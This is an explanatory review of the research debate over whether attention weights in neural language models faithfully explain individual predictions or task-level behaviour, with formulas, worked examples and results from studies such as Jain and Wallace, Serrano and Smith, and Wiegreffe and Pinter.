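# Attention as an explanation of single predictions and of whole tasks

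## What does it mean for attention to explain one prediction or a whole task?

Attention is a component of neural networks that merges many vectors into one by taking their weighted sum. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed it for machine translation, and it has since become a standard part of language models. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 for one position in the input, so it is easy to print the weights over a sentence as a heatmap, with heavily weighted words in a darker colour. Many researchers came to read these heatmaps as explanations, assuming that the dark words led the model to its output.

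Since 2019 researchers have argued over whether that reading is right. The question is hard to settle partly because "attention explains the model" can mean several things. It can be a claim about one prediction, such as why a classifier labelled a particular film review negative, or about what attention contributes to a task in general. These claims need different tests, and a good result on one test may be very weak evidence for the other claim.

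### How an attention layer works

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. An encoder then processes these vectors into hidden states, one per token. In most of the early studies the encoder was a recurrent network, which reads the text one token at a time, often in both directions, and carries information from one token to the next. A word's hidden state therefore also holds information about other words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each hidden state in their model "contains information about the whole input sequence", with a strong focus on the words nearby.

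The attention layer compares each hidden state hᵢ with another vector, called the query (q), and computes a score eᵢ for how well the two match. There are two common ways to do this. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network, in what is now called additive attention:

eᵢ = v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Here v, W₁ and W₂ are parameters that the model learns in training. The alternative is a plain dot product, which Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried among other options:

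eᵢ = q · hᵢ

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) divided the dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. Vectors with many entries tend to produce large dot products, and the researchers suspected that these slow down training.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum c:

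αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

For example, suppose the three-token text "a dull film" has hidden states with two entries each: (1, −1) for "a", (0, 2) for "dull" and (1, 0) for "film". If the query is (1, 1), the unscaled dot products are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The next layer receives only the weighted sum, (0.33, 1.24). A heatmap would show "dull" as by far the darkest word.

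### Where the query comes from

The formulas don't specify what the query is, because that depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) sorts language tasks into three types, which differ in what serves as the query when one attention layer sits on top of a recurrent network.

| Task type | Example | Source of the query | Attention weights per input |
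|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sequence | Labelling a review positive or negative | A learned vector, the same for every text | One set |
| Pair-sequence | Judging whether a premise supports a hypothesis | The hidden state that sums up the second text | One set |
| Generation | Translating a sentence | The current state of the decoder, the part that writes the output | A new set for each output word |

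In single-sequence tasks, the text is the only input to attention. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, described their learned vector as a fixed query along the lines of "what is the informative word". Each hidden state's score depends only on its own content, which is why Vashishth and colleagues regard attention in these tasks as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down. In a pair-sequence task, by contrast, the weights on the premise can change whenever the hypothesis does.

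Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which replaces the recurrent network with attention throughout. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each query against the keys and uses the resulting weights to sum the values. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, so every token has its own set of weights over its tokens. A transformer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, then joins their outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix.

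Even a small transformer can have more than a hundred attention heads. The original transformer had 144, with eight in each attention sub-layer, one such sub-layer in each of six encoder layers, and two in each of six decoder layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) examines models including the smallest version of GPT-2, which also has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 672 (28 layers of 24). Both are small by current standards.

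This makes a heatmap of a transformer harder to interpret than one of a recurrent classifier. The recurrent model has a single set of attention weights, and everything the classifier receives passes through that weighted sum. A transformer has many heads, so whoever draws the heatmap has to pick one or average over many. The first few tokens often get a large share of the weight whatever they mean, so an average may mostly reflect their position. Information also travels outside attention, because each layer adds its input back to its output and contains a second sub-layer that processes every position separately.

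### How heatmaps came to be read as explanations

The practice began with translation. Earlier neural systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and they translated long sentences much less well. Attention instead gave the decoder access to all the hidden states. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the English-to-French system of Bahdanau and colleagues scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and a comparable system without attention scored 17.82.

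They also plotted the weights as a grid, with source words on one side and translated words on the other. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, the bright squares ran backwards across the phrase. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it put weight on both English words when producing the French article, which makes sense because the right article depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues took the plots to show which source positions "were considered more important when generating the target word". Their evidence was four sample sentences and the observation that the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

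For translation this is at least a reasonable check, since a bilingual reader knows roughly which words correspond. Classification has no such correspondence to check against, but researchers interpreted attention the same way there. Yang and colleagues printed heatmaps of restaurant reviews in which words like "delicious" and "amazing" stood out, and wrote that attention gives "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Vaswani and colleagues were more cautious, noting as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". When Jain and Wallace opened the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), they could list half a dozen papers that claimed attention was interpretable, but knew of none that had formally evaluated the assumption behind that claim.

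### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

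Asking people whether a heatmap looks right therefore cannot show that it is faithful, because people who already understood the model's computation would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the heatmap is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting did not show how the model reached its answers.

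Recent work on language models supports the distinction. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used an inference dataset in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. For GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model, they measured how much the highlighted tokens overlapped with the human markings and how well the same tokens did on a test of faithfulness. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.04 in absolute value for all three models. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one.

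Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest identifying the models, tasks and kinds of input for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Local and global explanations

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the debate and related it to a wider distinction between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global explanations, which give clues about how the model behaves as a whole. They found that the debate over attention is mainly about local explanation, although some researchers use attention globally, especially those who study what individual heads in transformers do. They accepted that these studies can yield global explanations, but added that such explanations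 do not meet the need to explain single decisions.

Most studies in the survey drew their conclusions from one or two tasks that the researchers chose, often text classification, and recurrent networks were the most common architecture. Few studies had considered attention as explanation in models with many heads.

The original papers use "local" and "global" in other senses. Luong and colleagues call attention global when it is a weighted sum over all the words of the source sentence, and local when it is a weighted sum over a window around one position (in their experiments, ten words to either side). Their terms describe how a model computes, and either kind of attention could serve in either kind of explanation. Vaswani and colleagues use "global" for dependencies that span the whole input and output. The terms "single-input explanation" and "task-level explanation" avoid the confusion.

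### Three claims about attention

Researchers debating whether attention is an explanation have often conflated three claims: that particular tokens drove a particular output, that a task needs learned attention, and that an attention head plays a consistent role across a dataset.

Readers usually take a heatmap to mean that the highlighted tokens drove this output. That is a causal claim about one input, so testing it requires changing that input and observing the output. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate one such test with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", in which attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full phrase a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50. With only the two highlighted words left, the score is 0.72, so they preserve 79% of the difference. That number means little by itself, since another pair of words might do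 as well. The highlighted words also beat 46 of 50 random selections of the same size, which is much better evidence.

Changing the weights is a different test from removing the words, because the weights apply to hidden states. Suppose the classifier in the "a dull film" example multiplies the two entries of the weighted sum by −1 and −0.5, adds them up, and labels the text negative if the total is below zero. The total is −0.955. Swapping the weights of "dull" and "film" makes the heatmap point to "film" but leaves the total unchanged, because this classifier gets the same value, −1, from either hidden state. Something similar can happen in a real recurrent network, where the hidden state for "film" may contain the information that the film was dull. Researchers disagree about how much such a swap proves. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain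 and Wallace that attention can provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

Researchers usually repeat tests of this kind over many inputs and report an average. Basu and Chakraborty did this for seven language models, keeping only the fifth of the tokens with the most attention. On sentences from film reviews, those tokens beat random ones between 45% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. On the inference dataset, the range was 64% to 86%. These averages cover a whole dataset, but they still concern explanations of single inputs. They indicate how reliably attention picks out the important tokens, but don't show what attention does for the task.

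To test whether a task needs learned attention, one trains the same model again with every token given equal weight and compares the accuracy of the two versions. Yang and colleagues ran this comparison on the model that produced their heatmaps, and the version with equal weights did nearly as well. Learned attention improved accuracy on all six of their datasets, but by no more than 1.6 percentage points. On restaurant reviews from 2013, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.2%. A convolutional network that ignored the division of documents into sentences had reached 59.7%, so most of the improvement over that network came without learned attention.

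Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and that datasets on which equal weights do just as well are poor places to test whether attention is explanation. This is sensible advice for choosing a dataset, but it doesn't settle whether a heatmap explains a single prediction. The model with equal weights is a different model. Its success shows that the task can be done without learned attention, though the original model may still have relied on its weights for a given review. Conversely, if accuracy collapses without learned attention, the weights matter for the task, but the most heavily weighted token in a particular sentence may not be the one that mattered most.

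**This head plays a steady role across a dataset.** The evidence for this claim is a pattern over many inputs. For example, one can count how often a head's largest weight goes from a verb to its direct object, and compare the result with that of a simple rule such as "always choose the next word". *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reviews such studies on BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text and then adapted to particular tasks. Some of BERT's heads track particular grammatical relations better than such rules, though no single head does well on all of them.

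A regularity of this sort describes where the weights go. Showing that the model depends on it requires an intervention, such as removing the head. Sun and colleagues also describe a translation study in which removing many heads did little harm, so a task does not necessarily need every head in the model.

Dangal and Shakya also found, in small generative language models, that average attention can describe a model without showing what causes its behaviour. Averaged over all heads and layers, attention in each model fell steeply with distance over the first 40 to 50 tokens and then levelled off. They then raised the scores of function words, such as articles and prepositions, in every head, and these words received 16% to 24% more attention at short distances. The change did not measurably affect the performance of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, and on OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly cancelled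 out. LLaMA-3.2-3B may have got slightly worse, but they ran that test with only two random seeds. They also did not confirm that attention had shifted at the longer distances where they looked for effects. The result is evidence against treating average attention as a cause of behaviour, but individual heads could still matter.

A head's steady role across many sentences also doesn't establish why a model gave one particular output. A head may link verbs to their objects in thousands of sentences without having affected the label of a given review. Even if heatmaps turn out to be unfaithful for single reviews, the head may still link verbs to their objects, as the grammatical studies found.

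## What do tests on a single input show?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the dark words in a heatmap produced the output, attention should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction. They used rank correlation to compare the orders. To test the second expectation, they shuffled the attention weights in trained models, and then searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output.

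Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They trained it separately on each of a dozen tasks. These included film reviews (single sentences in SST, whole reviews in IMDb), hospital discharge summaries, questions about CNN news articles, bAbI's artificial stories, and SNLI's premise-and-hypothesis pairs.

### Comparing attention with other rankings

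Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The gradient of a word is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes very slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it, on the grounds that a heatmap should tell the reader how much a word matters given the attention it gets. Leave-one-out is simpler: delete the word, run the whole model again, and measure how far the output moves. They measured that movement as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the class probabilities:

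TVD(y, y′) = ½ Σᵢ |yᵢ − y′ᵢ|

If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7, the probability of "negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the distance is 0.2.

Each method now gives every token a score, and Kendall's tau compares the two rankings. It takes every pair of tokens and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

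τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A tau of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. In the "a dull film" example, attention ranks "dull" first, "film" second and "a" third. If leave-one-out ranks "dull" first, "a" second and "film" third, the two methods agree on the top word and on two of the three pairs, but tau is only 0.33. This is because tau counts a disagreement over two unimportant words as heavily as one over the most important word.

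The table gives the mean tau that Jain and Wallace found on nine of their datasets. A range covers the means for the different predicted classes. The averaging encoder is a simpler model that processes each token separately.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Share of inputs with significant tau | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
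| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 31–48% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 100% | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 0.23 | 46% | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.30 | 93% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 46–57% | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

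The share of significant results depends heavily on the length of the text. On SST, a tau of about 0.40 was significant in only 59% of inputs, while on CNN a tau half that size was significant in 99%. By the standard formula for two unrelated rankings, a 19-token text needs a tau of about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, and a 761-token text needs only about 0.05. A significant result on a long article therefore shows only that some relationship exists, possibly a very weak one.

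Jain and Wallace admitted that what counts as a high tau is subjective, and that irrelevant words could be lowering it. But they argued that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, the agreement between those two was more than 0.2 higher than attention's agreement with either. SNLI was an exception.

That reply works for recurrent networks but not for transformers. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with five newer attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Attention's mean tau with the other methods was 0.18 on the BiLSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT. On the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed more with one another than with attention, with a mean tau of 0.43. On DistilBERT, their mean tau with one another was only 0.11. If correct methods had to agree, at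 most one of them could be right. Neely and colleagues suggest that several rankings can be equally faithful. If two words together make a contradiction, for example, there may be no answer to which is more important. Other correlation measures gave similar results, and in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation.

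In a language model, averaging can produce a closer match. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) multiplied each attention weight in Qwen2.5-0.5B by the size of the vector that the head passes on. They then averaged the attention each token received over all 336 heads and all output positions. Over 85 documents, this average had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.635 with a gradient-based measure of each token's influence, compared with 0.534 without the multiplication (these values are not directly comparable with tau). The gradient-based measure covers influence on outputs throughout a document, so the match doesn't explain any one predicted word. The pattern of influence may not depend on attention either, because influence scores from models with no attention mechanism matched the transformers' average attention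 about as well. This suggests that some words in a text are influential for almost any model.

### Why the encoder makes a difference

With the averaging encoder, agreement with gradients rose on every dataset, most dramatically on bAbI 2, where tau went from 0.17 to 0.84. The reason lies in what the hidden states contain. For a two-class task, the models of Jain and Wallace multiply the weighted sum of hidden states by a learned vector θ to get a number called the logit, and then convert the logit to a probability. The logit is therefore a weighted average of one score per token:

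logit = Σₜ αₜsₜ, where sₜ = θ · hₜ

In the averaging encoder, the hidden state hₜ depends only on word t. If the attention weights are held fixed, a small change to that word can affect the logit only through αₜsₜ, so the word's gradient is αₜ times a factor specific to that word. In a BiLSTM, the same change also affects the hidden states of the words before and after it, so the word's gradient depends on their attention weights as well as its own.

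Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that gradients and similar methods usually follow the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas attention weights describe only one point along it.

The higher tau for the averaging encoder is partly built into the calculation, since its gradients contain the attention weight as a factor. Leave-one-out has no such link, because the model recomputes the attention weights after each deletion, and the averaging encoder still scored about 0.375 higher on average. The simpler encoder is not always an acceptable substitute for a BiLSTM, because it classified texts about as well but did markedly worse at question answering, which includes the bAbI tasks.

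### Shuffling the weights

The permutation test measures how much the output changes when the attention weights are shuffled, so it doesn't rely on another ranking of the tokens being right. For each input, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once and kept its hidden states. They then randomly reassigned the attention weights among the tokens 100 times, each time recomputing the output and recording its total variation distance from the original output. They took the median of these distances.

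Shuffling the weights should do little if they are nearly equal, so the informative inputs are those where one token has a large weight. Jain and Wallace found many such inputs on which the median change was still small. In one negative film review, the heatmap highlighted "waste" and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

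Part of this stability comes from the probability scale. To change a probability by 0.006, the logit must move by about half a unit or more when the probability is near 0.01, but only by about 0.02 when it is near 0.5. A confident prediction can therefore stay almost the same even when there is a real shift inside the model.

The main reason is visible in the formula for the logit. Suppose a text has four tokens with scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and attention weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The logit is

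0.85 × 2.0 + 0.05 × 2.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 2.0

Swapping the first two weights moves the dark spot on the heatmap from the first token to the second. The logit becomes 2.08, and the probability rises from 0.881 to 0.889. If the scores are instead 4, 0, 0 and 0, with the same starting weights, the logit starts at 3.4 and the same swap lowers it to 0.2. The probability falls from 0.97 to 0.55.

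Swapping the weights of tokens i and j changes the logit by (αᵢ − αⱼ)(sⱼ − sᵢ). In the "a dull film" example, swapping the two largest weights had no effect because both scores were −1. So an attention weight matters only to the extent that the vectors differ in the direction the classifier uses. Recurrent encoders tend to make these vectors similar. Bastings and Filippova cite later work that found high similarity among the hidden states of LSTMs.

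In the first case, the heatmap is accurate about where the logit came from, since the first token supplied 1.7 of the total of 2.0. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model needed that token, or that attending to another word would have changed the answer.

### Searching for adversarial attention

Random shuffles might miss the most revealing alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them directly. For each input, they looked for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that still gave almost the same output. They measured the difference between two sets of weights as Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with their average m:

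JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), where m = ½(α + α′)

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when no token has weight in both sets. In the example with nearly equal scores, the swap gives a divergence of 0.43. Moving all the weight to the fourth token gives 0.59 and leaves the logit at exactly 2.0.

Jain and Wallace searched for several alternative sets of weights at once. They rewarded each set for differing from the original and from the other sets, and penalised any set that moved the output by more than a total variation distance of 0.01 for text classification or 0.05 for question answering. For each input, they reported the largest divergence from the original among the sets that stayed within the limit.

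This was often close to the maximum. In the review above, the search found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find for inputs with one very large attention weight, but every dataset had many such inputs for which quite different weights gave the same prediction.

The clearest exception was the positive class of the Diabetes data, in which the model reads a discharge summary and predicts whether the patient's record carries a diabetes code. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could find only weights similar to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights worked just as well. Jain and Wallace think that a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis, which would make these inputs resemble the example with scores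 of 4, 0, 0 and 0. If a summary contains no such words, where the weight goes hardly affects the output. Tau does not reflect this difference (its mean was 0.38 for the positive class and 0.47 for the negative), probably because nearly all of the 1,858 tokens in an average summary are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search should not be able to choose weights freely for each input. The search still shows that the hidden states and the output don't determine the heatmap. It is weaker evidence against the original weights as an explanation, since they may still be one of several valid ones.

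### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the rest of the model, and did not examine how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen attention weights to zero, scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to 1, and reran the classifier. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

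They used four datasets: questions from Yahoo Answers, sorted into ten topics, and reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their models were hierarchical, like that of Yang and colleagues, with a final attention layer over sentences, while others had a single attention layer over all the words. They counted an erasure as a decision flip if it changed the model's top class.

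In the hierarchical recurrent models, they first erased only the largest weight, and compared the result with erasing another weight at random.

| Dataset | Largest weight flips the decision | Random weight flips the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The largest weight clearly carries some information, since erasing it flipped the decision about two to five times as often as erasing a random one. But the decision stayed the same in at least 85% of inputs. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer. They suggest that the evidence is often spread out, so that a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it. In the four-token example with nearly equal scores, erasing the weight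 of 0.85 and rescaling the rest likewise leaves the logit at 2.0, but with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the logit drops to 0.

Redundant evidence would make any single erasure look harmless, so Serrano and Smith next erased weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should get there after few erasures. They compared four:

- the size of the attention weight
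- a random order
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

For a simple two-class model like the one in the example, the gradient ranks tokens by their scores, and the product ranks them by weight times score. Both therefore use information about the vectors that is missing from the attention weights.

Attention's order often flipped decisions after fewer erasures than a random order, but it frequently needed many more than the gradient's order. In every model with an encoder, the inputs on which the gradient needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. However, in 14 of the 24 models, erasing only the gradient's top choice flipped fewer decisions than erasing only attention's. The gradient's advantage came from inputs that needed several erasures. Serrano and Smith could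 not find the smallest set that would flip each decision, because there are far too many possible sets, so they could show only that smaller sets than attention's often existed.

Even with the better rankings, the decision often changed only after a large share of the weights had been removed. This was most striking in the recurrent models that attend over whole documents, where a few words have high weights and hundreds have tiny ones. Decisions often stayed the same without any of the highly weighted words, so those words can't have been necessary for the output.

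The encoder also mattered here. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, in which a word's hidden state draws only on the two neighbours on each side, decisions flipped much sooner. Without an encoder they flipped sooner still, and attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. This fits the idea that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. Even without an encoder, ranking by the product of gradient and attention was often the most efficient.

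All of these models were text classifiers. A decision flip would be a poor measure for translation or language modelling, where almost any change might alter the chosen word. Such tests also have a general weakness, because erasing parts of a model's computation can create inputs unlike anything it saw in training.

### What the weights leave out

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives exactly how attention differs from other explanations in a small transformer, a classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output layer. With a single head, the classifier's output is again a weighted average of token scores, Σₜ αₜsₜ, where sₜ is now the token's value vector multiplied by the weights of the output layer.

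They proved that the gradient for token t has two parts, both proportional to αₜ. One describes what happens when the token's value vector changes and the attention weights stay fixed, which is the only part that survives in the frozen gradients of Jain and Wallace. The other describes what happens when the attention weights themselves change, and it is proportional to

αₜ(sₜ − Σᵤ αᵤsᵤ)

The term in brackets is the difference between the token's score and the average score. For the first token in the four-token example, this difference is 0 when the scores are nearly equal and 0.6 when they are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Giving a token more attention does not change the output if its score is average.

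Lopardo and colleagues did the same for LIME, a method that replaces random words with a placeholder many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long documents in which no word repeats, the LIME score of a word is approximately

³⁄₂ (αₜsₜ − α′ₜs′ₜ)

Here α′ₜ and s′ₜ are the attention weight and score that the placeholder would have in the same position. LIME measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would, so the choice of placeholder affects the result.

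Attention weights omit the value vectors and the output layer, which together determine each token's score. A token with a score of zero contributes nothing, even if it is dark on the heatmap. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. In one sentiment example, every method gave high importance to "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input (the gradient multiplied by the word's input vector) marked it as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" highest.

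The proofs cover only one layer, and errors in the approximation could build up in a deeper model. Lopardo and colleagues also tested a classifier with six layers and six heads. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME scores and average attention in the first layer was −0.424, and it rose to 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. Attention in that review was a fair guide to how strongly each word affected the prediction, but not to whether the word made it more positive or more negative. We can't tell from one review how typical this is.

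Similar omissions matter in much larger models. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures a token's contribution to the output of an attention layer as the product of three quantities: its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the layer's output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. The cosine is negative if the value vector points against the output. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text often contributes very little despite its high attention weight.

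They then ran erasure tests on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They exempted tokens that behave like the first one, because removing these would have disadvantaged attention in particular. Raw attention was still the worst of the four rankings they compared. Multiplying it by the length of the value vector helped, and also accounting for direction gave the best results on every model.

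## What changes when the test covers a whole dataset?

Shuffling, adversarial search and erasure all change a trained model's attention weights for one input at a time. Wiegreffe and Pinter doubted that this could settle whether attention is an explanation. They found Jain and Wallace's rank correlations convincing, but argued that the shuffled and adversarial weights did not support the same conclusion. For their own four tests, they trained complete models and compared them across whole test sets.

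### Two objections to changing the weights by hand

A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, but Jain and Wallace set each weight directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that no trained model had produced these adversarial weights, and that perhaps none could do so consistently. They wanted to see a complete model that computes very different weights and still makes the same predictions.

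Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the demand that a prediction have only one explanation, and they were not surprised that the search for adversarial weights succeeded. An average IMDb review has 179 attention weights, and there are usually very many ways to set them so that they add up to 1 and leave the two-class output unchanged. The search could also choose weights separately for each review. It had less freedom in question answering, and in the examples that Jain and Wallace printed for those datasets, the adversarial weights had moved to another occurrence of the correct word.

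Jain later accepted much of this. In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) reviewed the dispute and Jain's replies. Jain agreed that researchers should study the attention model rather than the heatmap, but asked why they then print heatmaps of a handful of examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. This question matters to someone reading a single heatmap. If "brilliant" and "moving" would each be enough to make the model label a review positive, dark shading on "brilliant" is informative only if the model relied on that word.

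The first objection can also be used against attention. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue from the philosophy of science that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. As Bibal and colleagues summarise the argument, nobody can separate the attention layer's link to the output from the rest of the model. This seems too strong, since anyone can change the weights and record what happens, though it is hard to know what the result implies about the unaltered model.

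### Does the model need learned attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same BiLSTM with additive attention as Jain and Wallace, on six of their two-class datasets. For the uniform-attention baseline, they retrained the model with every hidden state given equal weight. The table shows F1, a score that is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and produces few false positives.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights | Difference |
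|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Learned attention helped most on the two sets of hospital discharge summaries (one of them, Anemia, involves telling chronic from acute anaemia). These texts average about 2,000 tokens, and equal weights probably dilute the few words that matter. Learned attention made almost no difference on the news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them from their remaining tests, but they kept SST as a borderline case. Even on IMDb the gain was modest, and Jain and Wallace had reported an F1 of 0.88 with learned attention, about what Wiegreffe and Pinter got with equal weights.

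Transformers need a different version of this test, because attention is their only means of moving information between tokens. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) averaged each head's attention weights over many texts in pre-trained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models. The researchers then used these averages for every input, so that a token's weights depended only on its position. They kept the models frozen and trained only a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

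Replacing all the heads in this way lowered performance by only 8% on average, and replacing half of them usually did no harm. The loss varied between tasks. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for recognising names fell from 0.92 to 0.89, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. In about 90% of this model's averaged patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours. If a constant pattern can replace a head without loss, a heatmap of that head probably reveals little about a particular input.

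This test changes an existing model, while the uniform baseline trains a new one, so the test is better evidence of what the existing model relies on. The result may not hold for stronger models, however, since the better models in the study lost more. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) suggests one reason. It found that transformers with fixed random attention can do many tasks, and that they fall behind largely because they can't form induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so its attention weights have to change with the text.

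### How much do the weights vary between training runs?

Jain and Wallace had no baseline for how different two sets of attention weights normally are. To get one, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more models with different random seeds, which set the initial parameters. They measured how far the attention weights of these models diverged from the original model's.

On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, they already differed a lot from one run to the next when the summary had no diabetes code, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries are less remarkable than they first seem.

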